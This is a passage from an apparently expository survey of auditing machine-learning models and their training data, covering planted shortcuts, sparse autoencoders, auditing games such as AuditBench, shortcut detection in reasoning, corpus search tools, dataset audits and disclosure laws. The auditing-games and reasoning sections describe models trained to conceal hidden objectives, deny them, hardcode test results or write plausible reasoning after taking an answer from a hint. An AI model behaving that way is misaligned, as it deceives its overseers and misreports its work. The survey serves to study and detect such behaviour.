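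| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

For dogs, the heatmaps highlighted the tag slightly more in the model without the planted flaw than in the flawed one, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. The blur was even harder to detect, and no heatmap method showed it reliably.

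Adebayo and colleagues also compared flawed and sound models on images without any cue, which may be the only images a user has. They conclude that heatmaps don't reveal the flaw in this case, but their results are less clear-cut. For three of the four heatmap methods on hand X-rays, the two models' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the team's own scale. The heatmaps differed, but a user with only one model has no sound copy to compare it with.

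Two other kinds of explanation also required the user to know what to look for. Concept tests measure how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. They detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but only after the user had named those cues. The other kind ranks training images by their effect on a decision, and the user has to pick a test image that contains the cue.

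The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who knew nothing about possible cues gave flawed models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from people who had been told about the cues and used concept tests.

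*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation. For now, a heatmap seems most useful for suggesting a test like the one on the Ferrari, in which someone changes the suspected cue and checks whether the answer changes.

### Deleting a gender cue feature by feature

A heatmap shows which part of an input matters, but not what the model takes from that part. In a biography, for example, the word "she" could matter because of its grammar or because of its gender. Sparse autoencoders can separate such uses. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, and a single number in the list usually responds to many unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list x as a sum of features:

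x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ that depends on the text, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features describe each token. Training determines the features, and people then label each one by reading the texts in which it is strongest and checking which next words become more or less likely when they switch it off.

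Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a planted shortcut. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender indicated the profession perfectly. The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They then looked for the features behind its decisions. If m is the classifier's error, the effect of deleting one feature is roughly

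change in m ≈ −fᵢ × (slope of m with respect to fᵢ)

This straight-line estimate avoids rerunning the model for each of thousands of features. To make it more accurate, the team measured the slope at ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength.

They found 67 important features, read examples for each, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Some of these promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. Deleting the 55 features is the main step of their method, SHIFT. The user can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced test set that includes female professors and male nurses. The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

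| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Although it was trained without any examples of male nurses, the repaired classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. Deleting individual neurons worked much less well, even when the team used the balanced data to choose them.

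SHIFT doesn't require the user to know the shortcut in advance, but this test can't show how well it works without that knowledge, because Marks and colleagues both planted the gender cue and judged the features. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained, and nobody can inspect a shortcut hidden in that remainder. Larger models and tasks would also involve far more than 67 features.

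Later work on the same biographies has mostly tested removing a cue that researchers already knew about. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy from autoencoders specialised in rare concepts, but the method used gender labels to choose which features to delete. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), researchers studied three language models and picked out the features that correlated with gender.

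The result also depends on who judges the features. In *FIND* (2020), a forerunner of SHIFT, crowd workers looked at a word cloud for each feature of a text classifier and voted on which features to switch off. This increased the gender bias on two collections of abusive comments. The bias mostly fell when one annotator switched off every feature that involved gender words, even those that also helped to detect abuse. This removed an average of 18 out of 30 features. The word clouds may have misrepresented some of the features, in which case careful judges would have made the same mistakes.

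### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators know that a model may have a hidden flaw but not what it is. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known game with human players. Researchers gave a language model the hidden goal of getting high training scores by unintended means, and trained it to conceal this goal. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and investigators can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

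AuditBench uses a language model as the player, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third hardcodes the expected test results when a programming task is impossible.

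Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by fine-tuning some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 made-up documents that described it. They then trained all of them not to confess, either by only showing them acceptable answers or by also penalising confessions. This gives four models for each behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool. The table gives the overall success rates the study reports for individual tools.

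| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Conversations from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

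In the three best tools, a helper model wrote many different prompts, ran them all and gave the results to the investigator. Without the helper, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than chatting. The techniques work without access to the weights but need more control over the model's input than a chat window gives.

Tools that use a model's internals helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that the team had trained with made-up documents and the milder training against confession. On models trained with conversations and the milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models given the stricter training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

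Such tools helped the investigator find one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation. It found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With two of the tools that use a helper model, it succeeded in 15 runs without looking inside the model.

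The investigator also failed to use good evidence. For the model that hardcodes test results, the autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A stronger investigator might have used the clue, so the low scores partly reflect the investigator model's ability.

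Two newer tools look more promising, and both need access to the suspect model's weights. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes extra weights that make a model report behaviours it has learned. Researchers train these weights once, on other models with known planted behaviours, and then add them to the suspect model without training it further. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool substantially outperformed one with any earlier tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a limited part of the suspect model instead, which worked on all seven models tested. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should get a model's weights partly so that they can fine-tune it, and the fine-tuning results support this argument more than the autoencoder's results do.

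The second tool's evaluation started with 13 AuditBench models. A model was kept only if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unaltered Qwen3-14B. Six failed. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that their main Llama models showed each behaviour more than the original model did, but that is a weaker test. Some failures in an auditing game may therefore occur because the model barely shows its planted flaw.

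### Catching a shortcut during reasoning

An auditor may also want to know whether a model took a shortcut in a particular answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, but they can take the answer from a hint and then write plausible steps that lead to it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, detect this from when the model settles on its answer.

The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. In the mathematics version, they told an unaltered model that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was correct. They trained a second model on questions numbered with their correct answers, and a third with a faulty grader that accepted any multiple of five. In the first two cases, an answer counted as a shortcut if it was right but became wrong when the researchers removed the hint. With the faulty grader, an answer counted as a shortcut if a correct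 grader would have rejected it.

The detector cuts the reasoning off after each step, adds words that introduce a final answer, and measures how undecided the model is:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the model's probability for each possible next token. H is zero if the model is certain and large if many tokens are about equally likely. H falls gradually during sound reasoning, while a model that uses a shortcut is often nearly certain from the start. The detector combines H from every step into one score.

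For a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the detector's AUC on mathematics was 0.78 with the professor's hint, 0.87 with the numbered questions and above 0.9 with the faulty grader. On programming questions, the corresponding figures were only 0.64, 0.77 and 0.77. The detector still did better than GPT-4o did by reading the reasoning. Asking the model how confident it was proved unreliable, and in several tests was worse than guessing. Early confidence can also be innocent, because a good model can answer an easy question without writing out any reasoning first. The mathematics questions Zhang and colleagues used were all challenging, so false alarms may be more common in ordinary use.

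Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tried to predict a problem before the model answers. They wrote 155 sets of four physics questions that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. For each set, they used a computer algebra system to prove that the detail couldn't affect the answer. In the floor-area example, Qwen2.5-7B answered all four questions correctly, but the probability it gave to the correct answer fell by almost two thirds between the smallest area and the largest. The team counted a model as sensitive to the detail if this probability fell by about 40% or more. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive in half of the sets it was scored on, and Llama-3.1-8B in 23%.

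A simple classifier using Qwen's internal activity at the end of the question predicted this sensitivity with an AUC of 0.760. A classifier using only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, a difference too small to rule out chance. On 15 new sets, the internal classifier scored 0.820 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 within a single type of irrelevant detail, so part of its success came from telling the types apart.

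Access to the internals did allow a repair. Disabling four attention heads, which move information between tokens, cancelled the sensitivity in 20 strongly affected sets. Mishra and colleagues changed only the questions and planted nothing in the model, so their answer key applies to a weakness that the model acquired in its ordinary training.

### Whether planted flaws are realistic

The main objection to planted flaws is that they may be too easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers compared the internal activity of 33 fine-tuned models with that of the originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An automated investigator that used these differences far outperformed one that could only prompt the models. The researchers conclude that the traces are artificially strong.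 Developers normally fine-tune a model on a wide mixture of data, which should leave weaker and more scattered traces.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, many from real users, and looks for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 answers.

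The researchers used these experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and a network that describes the activity in words. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to estimate whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its estimates. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

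Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. Narrow fine-tuning leaves the model with a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word, so an investigator only has to notice something out of place. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The third tool's output included the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes making such tools clearly useful to automated investigators as an open challenge.

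Supporters of these tools can reply that the tools are meant to suggest ideas, which people then test in other ways. The team looked at four published cases in which one of the tools had suggested a cause, and in each case Claude could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases aren't many, though, and the main test covered only behaviours that an auditor can explain without the tools, by editing the prompt. The tools might be more useful for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model silently recognised a test, but nobody can check the tools' answers to those questions.

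Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviour, unlike a model that relies on a watermark. The difficulty also depends on how the flaw was trained into the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three medical biases in Llama-3.1-8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and giving Asian patients low doses. They varied the training and had an automated investigator examine the 163 resulting models that showed their bias clearly enough.

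The investigator was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. It did better with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Tools that read the model's internals improved the results for race, but steering the model towards honesty worsened the results for age. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less if they had stayed better at ordinary conversation. We therefore can't correct the scores by assuming that planted flaws are always easier, or always harder, to find by a fixed amount.

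Researchers disagree about how to make planted flaws more natural. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends adding as much unrelated data to the fine-tuning as possible. Wang and colleagues added general conversations, and in all six comparisons this made the model's reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's. Their medical models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so there was nothing for the extra data to fix. They prefer to mix the weights of the original and the altered model:

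W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(altered)

In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak to use at q = 0.6. Lowering q moves the altered model towards the original, which also restored its medical accuracy. This makes the altered model more like a normal one in general, but the bias still comes from a small, deliberately built dataset.

A good score on planted flaws therefore shows that a method can work, but it doesn't measure the share of natural flaws the method will find. Methods can also be tested affordably on natural behaviours. An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system costs one or two dollars and requires only the ability to run the model on edited prompts, so outside auditors could do it too.

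## Auditing what the training data contain

Someone looking through the training images could have noticed the watermark that identified the horse pictures before the model was trained. But that collection had fewer than 10,000 photographs, and a modern language model trains on billions of documents. Auditors can read a small random sample of such a corpus, search all of it for something they already suspect, or run a classifier over it. If the developer keeps the corpus secret, auditors depend on what the developer publishes about it.

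### What a sample can show

A small sample is enough for a common property. To estimate the share p of documents that have the property, to within a margin e at 95% confidence, an auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

random documents. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so 385 documents give a margin of at most five percentage points, however large the corpus is.

Tan and Wang (2024), in *1.5-Pints Technical Report*, chose training data for a small language model by having two people read 385 documents from each candidate dataset. The readers answered yes or no to whether each document explained something well, whether it was toxic, and whether the text was clean. The highest-scoring datasets went into the corpus. The five-point margin of error for a sample of this size covers only chance differences in which documents were drawn, not the readers' mistakes. Tan and Wang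 admit that they couldn't always check the facts in long or complicated documents.

Rare content is a different matter. If 385 documents include no toxic ones, the reader can be 95% confident only that the toxic share is below about 0.8%, and 0.8% of a billion documents is eight million. For something that occurs once in a million documents, the chance of missing it in n random draws is

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

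which falls to 5% only after about three million draws. At a minute per document, that is 50,000 hours of reading for a single sighting, while a corpus of a billion documents would contain about a thousand such items. Even a thousand could matter, as Salman and colleagues' experiments with yellow squares suggest.

Auditors can find more faults in a sample if they have first noticed a pattern in where the faults occur. Tan and Wang noticed that faulty computer-generated examples tended to be unusually long, so they read all the longest examples in their fine-tuning data and rejected any dataset in which more than 10% of these contained invented content.

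### Searching trillions of words

A search can find a single document among billions if the auditor knows what wording to look for. Scanning the whole corpus for each query would take too long, so search tools sort it in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes, ordered alphabetically by suffix.

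| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | a |
| 2 | 1 | aabaca |
| 3 | 2 | abaca |
| 4 | 4 | aca |
| 5 | 3 | baca |
| 6 | 5 | ca |

Each occurrence of a search term is the start of a suffix, and suffixes with the same start are next to each other in the list. The first four rows start with "a", so "a" occurs four times, at positions 6, 1, 2 and 4. To find the first and last matching rows, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the row it is searching for, and repeats. A list of five trillion entries takes about 42 halvings, and a list twice as long takes one more.

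Infini-gram sorts tokens instead of letters. It keeps the text and the starting positions on disk, where together they take seven bytes per token. The team indexed four public corpora totaling about five trillion tokens. In one of them, with 1.4 trillion tokens, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of how long or common the phrase was. Building that index took about two days on a single machine.

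The index is several times as large as the text, so it becomes expensive to store for bigger collections. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep only every 32nd starting position, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the program can compute the other positions. Their index is 44% as large as the text, and they used it to make 46 terabytes of web text searchable. Searches are slower, and counting a 1,000-character string took 25 seconds in the largest corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that also accepts near matches and whose exact lookup is about 33 times faster than infini-gram's.

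Xu and colleagues used their index to check whether test questions had leaked into web data, since a test reveals little about a model that has already seen the questions. They split each test item into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted the item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in the corpus. Of 24 widely used benchmarks, 12 overlapped considerably with at least one corpus. The highest overlap was 40%, for SQuAD, a reading test.

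That figure may be too high, because for reading tests the team searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so they would be on the web even if nobody had ever posted the test. The method can also miss a leaked question that has been slightly reworded, because it has few exact matches.

### Tracing a model's wording

An auditor can also start from a model's answer and search the training data for its wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose full training data are public. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

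The program first finds the longest passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data. This is quick because a failed search in a suffix array still ends where the term would belong. In the table above, "acb" would come between "aca" and "baca". At least one of these neighbours shares as long a beginning with the search term as any entry in the array. Here it is "aca", which shares "ac". The program therefore needs only one search from each position in the answer, and it can run all these searches at once.

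Most of the matches are uninteresting phrases. To filter them, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which are the longest or most unusual. Ten tokens that each make up 1 in 100 tokens of all text score the same as four that each make up 1 in 100,000. The program keeps 23 passages from an average answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and merges the overlapping results. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents that share uncommon words with the question and answer.

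The tool's first three steps, which take the most computing, need 4.46 seconds on average. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool showed web pages with the same words. A calculation in the model's solution to a competition problem appeared verbatim in the data from a late stage of training. The model may therefore not have worked out that step by itself, which is useful to know when judging its mathematical ability.

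Other matches have little to do with the answer. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, asked OLMo 2 about vicarious trauma, the distress that people can develop from helping trauma victims. Its answer listed symptoms "such as anxiety, depression, burnout", and OLMoTrace found similar lists in documents about perfectionism and about the effects of nicotine and caffeine. Such results seem to be common. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the documents shown for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50.

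InfiniSearch is designed to search by meaning while keeping the fast index. A language model generates related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma, and the program searches for combinations of them. Ruckdeschel and colleagues broke the answer about trauma into eleven claims and searched for each. The documents they found were generally about the right subject and supported the claims. When they ranked these documents together with OLMoTrace's, the highest-ranked OLMoTrace document came 46th. This comparison favours InfiniSearch because the ranking measures relevance to the claim, which is also how InfiniSearch selected its documents.

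The tool's general test results are also mixed. On a standard set of search questions, adding related terms raised the share of relevant documents that matched at least one term from 69.6% to 85.0%. But the terms matched an average of 3.8 million documents per question, of which about 228 were relevant. After the program narrowed these down, its top 1,000 results contained 39% of the relevant documents, compared with 35% for plain BM25 and 81% for the best system in that competition. The first stage alone took about 33 seconds per question, on an index less than a hundredth the size of OLMo's.

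Neither tool shows which documents caused an answer. A model may have learned to list anxiety, depression and burnout together from thousands of texts, including some that use other words. A page that supports a claim in the answer may have had no effect on the model's output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating their matches as causes. Influence-based methods try to estimate the causes, but they need far more computation.

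### From small samples to whole corpora

Early audits of web text had to rely on samples. In 2021, Luccioni and Viviano examined 1% of the files in a snapshot of Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive used to build most public training corpora. They found hate speech on 2% to 6% of the pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, note that a lack of computing power kept the sample small.

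The same year, Dodge, Sap and colleagues audited C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. They examined which websites the text came from and what the cleaning had removed. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. This filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and about 6% of those in White-aligned English. Someone who looked only at the finished corpus would see little African American English and wouldn't know that the filter was partly responsible.

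*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), by Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, extended this kind of audit to several corpora. The team indexed 35 terabytes of data and compared the corpora's sources, duplicates, personal information and overlap with benchmarks. In two of the corpora, about half the documents were duplicates. Duplicated documents get extra weight in training, so counting only distinct documents can understate how often a model was trained on a phrase.

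The audit with the largest consequences examined LAION-5B, a list of five billion images and captions that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford reported that the list contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He identified about 3,200 suspected cases, largely by comparing digital fingerprints with those of known illegal images. This was fewer than one per million entries, so a random sample of 385 would almost certainly have contained none. LAION took the dataset offline and released a version without the detected links in August 2024.

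CommonPool, LAION-5B's successor, lists 12.8 billion images and captions. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched a random 0.1% of it for personal information. The sample still had 12.8 million entries, so they used software to find candidates and checked those by hand. For résumés, they searched the text in the images for terms such as "curriculum vitae". Of the 3,634 images they could download, 805 showed legible résumés that weren't obvious fakes. They counted only the 168 whose owners they could match to an online profile by at least three details, such as job title and city. Scaling up that count gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés in the full dataset. The true number is surely higher, because the search missed some résumés and many people have no public profile.

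The sample also contained images of credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates. About 113,000 entries mentioned a living celebrity, and most of these mentions were of Americans or Britons. Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else. A model that uses this dataset is trained on far more examples of public figures from some countries than from others, though the audit didn't test how this affects the model.

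CommonPool contains web addresses instead of images, and by April 2025 more than a fifth of the links in the sample no longer worked. A website can also replace the image at an address. So an audit of CommonPool today doesn't cover exactly the same images that earlier models learned from.

### What filters and searches get wrong

CommonPool's curators tried to protect people's privacy by blurring faces automatically. To check this, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 of the images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original tool had found none. The team looked at all 1,445 and saw real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in the rest. At that rate, between 100 and 119 million images in CommonPool have human faces that the blurring missed entirely. More than half of the missed faces were very small, but many were clear enough to recognise.

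Tools for finding personal information in text flagged random strings of digits as bank account or identity numbers so often that the team didn't trust any count it hadn't checked by hand.

In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured such errors in detecting watermarks, which image models have repeatedly learned as shortcuts. They tested four detectors on a standard collection, half of whose images have watermarks, and on 955 random images from CommonPool that they had labelled themselves.

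| Detector | F1, standard collection | F1, CommonPool | Share of flagged CommonPool images with a watermark | Share of CommonPool watermarks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 96.7 | 46.8 | 43% | 52% |
| MobileViTv2 | 88.5 | 19.2 | 11% | 75% |
| RolmOCR | 66.3 | 54.8 | 51% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.7 | 52.7 | 41% | 74% |

The detector that scored best on the standard collection came third on CommonPool, and the one that scored worst came first. Some decline was unavoidable, because only 11% of the CommonPool images had watermarks, and false alarms lower F1 more when watermarks are rare. But if YOLOv8 had kept its error rates from the standard collection, its F1 would have fallen only to about 89. Lee and colleagues found that the detectors tended to flag any image containing text. Text is a good cue in a collection where most of the text is watermarks, so the detectors themselves had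 apparently learned a shortcut.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of watermark detection when most images have no watermark. YOLOv8 classified about 87% of the CommonPool images correctly, but a program that labeled every image watermark-free would have been right about 89% of the time. The watermark score that comes with LAION-5B, which developers can use to avoid watermarked images, is no better. In a sample of 1,308 images, it found about half of the 176 watermarks, and two thirds of the images it flagged had none.

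When harmful content is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless documents. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of some kind of harmful document and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If one document in 10,000 is harmful, a million documents include 100 harmful ones. The classifier flags 99 of these along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so a person checking the results has to read about 100 documents to find one real case. Reading at random would take about 10,000, so the classifier is still useful for finding examples, but the number of documents it flags is about 100 times the number that are actually harmful.

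Lee and colleagues' own labels suggest that 9% to 13% of the images in CommonPool, well over a billion, have watermarks. To judge whether a model could use watermarks as a shortcut, an auditor would also need to know which subjects they appear with. A watermark that is equally common on pictures of horses and cars doesn't help a model tell the two apart. Most corpus audits report counts of single items, which can't show a spurious correlation. To find one, an auditor has to count how often two things occur together, as Drenkow and colleagues' G-AUDIT does for recorded attributes.

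The count also depends on where an auditor looks. Lee and colleagues found signs of a copyright claim on about 2.5% of the English-language entries, which suggests 122 million such entries in the whole dataset. Nearly 90% of those claims were in hidden information attached to the image file. A search of the captions alone would have found about one in twelve of them.

Word searches also ignore what the author is saying. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a public web corpus that a Swiss language-model project had filtered for training. They used Elasticsearch, a search engine that keeps a list of the documents containing each word. Elasticsearch can ignore word endings and tolerate spelling mistakes, which a suffix array can't do directly. Most searches took a fraction of a second, but those that allowed for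 misspellings averaged about 3.5 seconds in German.

Researchers then searched for insults and misinformation. In an English corpus, the top results for "vaccines cause autism" included pages that promote the claim, but about half of the results listed in the study reject it, including one where the phrase is part of a question answered "No". The top results for a German phrase meaning "shut your mouth" included a translation site and a shop selling mugs. The number of matches measures how often people use a phrase, and an auditor who treated it as the amount of misinformation or abuse would greatly overestimate both. Deleting every match would be worse, because it would remove many of the rebuttals along with the false claims.

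### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't run any of these searches on the corpora used to train most leading commercial models. Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they include copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. In its July 2025 template for this summary, the European Commission asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected from them. The Commission began enforcing such AI Act rules in August 2026.

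The list of domains is the most useful of these items for an auditor, who can visit the sites or look them up in Common Crawl. It would show, for example, whether a model's medical knowledge comes mainly from journals or forums. But it leaves out the many small sites where rare content is likely to be, and it doesn't show how much of each site remained after the developer filtered the data.

Orr (2026) calls the first disclosures vague in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. OpenAI's statement under the California law lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. That description would fit almost any large language model. Copyright holders can't use it to find out whether their work is included, and nobody could use it to estimate how the data represent different groups of people.

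The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by Stanford researchers and colleagues, scores AI companies on what they publish. Its December 2025 edition found that training data is among the subjects companies reveal least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM depends less on its models than most of the others do.

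Developers have reasons not to disclose their training data. xAI sued to overturn the California law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. A detailed list of sources would also help people suing developers over copyright. Open projects face legal risks too. Ruckdeschel and colleagues warn that a public search tool could expose non-commercial researchers to legal action, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes private or copyrighted text easier to find. LAION had to withdraw its dataset because outsiders could inspect it, a pressure that a company with the same images in a secret dataset would not have faced.

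The trade-secret argument is more convincing for a developer's mix of sources and its filters, which may well have taken years of expensive experiments to work out, than for the frequency of a certain phrase, which seems less useful to a competitor. OLMoTrace would work for any developer that can search its own data, so a company could let approved auditors run counts and see short extracts without handing over the corpus. This would resemble the interface that Casper and colleagues propose for model weights.

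Orr doubts that more detailed lists of contents would be enough. A list doesn't show why a developer included one source and left out another, and those decisions determine whose data and interests count. For instance, outsiders don't know what determines which pages AI companies' own web crawlers visit. Research on crawlers suggests that page selection can favour older, well-linked English-language sites belonging to institutions. Orr also argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions that they could have made differently, but that documentation written afterwards usually makes the process look tidier than it was.

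The C4 audit supports Orr, because a filtering rule caused the loss of African American English, and a description of the finished corpus would have left that out. So does the CommonPool audit. CommonPool's curators had named their face detector and published its error rates, so Hong and colleagues knew what to test. But knowing the curators' reasons can't replace examining the data. The people who wrote C4's word list presumably wanted to remove obscenity, and even an honest account of their reasons wouldn't have mentioned dialect, because they hadn't noticed the effect. Auditors found it by comparing the text before and after filtering, so a developer that wants others to find its mistakes would have to keep a sample of what it removed and show it to them.

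Governments can demand records that the public never sees. In December 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security announced that police had found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the AI companies they had inspected that year. According to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026), the ministry didn't say how many companies that was or name any of them, so the percentage is weak evidence about the industry. One leading developer had left the vetting and training of its data labellers entirely to suppliers and hadn't kept track of their work, so even its staff would have had trouble explaining why the data were labelled as they were. The ministry urged companies to log where their data come from and how they use them.

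## Mapping and summarising billions of documents

An auditor who searches a corpus has to know what wording to look for, and a random sample rarely includes anything uncommon. Exploratory tools are meant to help people find problems nobody has thought of yet, by arranging or summarising the documents so that a person can notice something odd and investigate it. The most familiar ones draw a map of the corpus, with similar documents close together.

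### From documents to a map

Most maps are made in four steps. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. A second program, usually UMAP or t-SNE, reduces each embedding to two coordinates, so every document becomes a dot. A third program groups the dots into clusters. Finally, a language model reads some documents from each cluster and gives the cluster a name, such as "recipes" or "court rulings".

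*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) presents Apple's free tool for this, which runs in a web browser, and demonstrates it on 196,630 wine reviews. A user loads an ordinary data file, and the tool computes the embeddings, draws the map and labels the clusters. The user can then colour the dots by country, filter them by price and open any review. On an Apple laptop chip, the tool displayed up to 4 million artificial data points smoothly and more than 10 million with some stutter. Nomic Atlas, a commercial alternative, runs in the cloud and lets users search a map by wording or by meaning.

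Ten million is 1% of a billion, and screens impose a limit of their own. A screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels has about 8.3 million of them, so a billion documents come to

1,000,000,000 / (3,840 × 2,160) ≈ 120 documents per pixel

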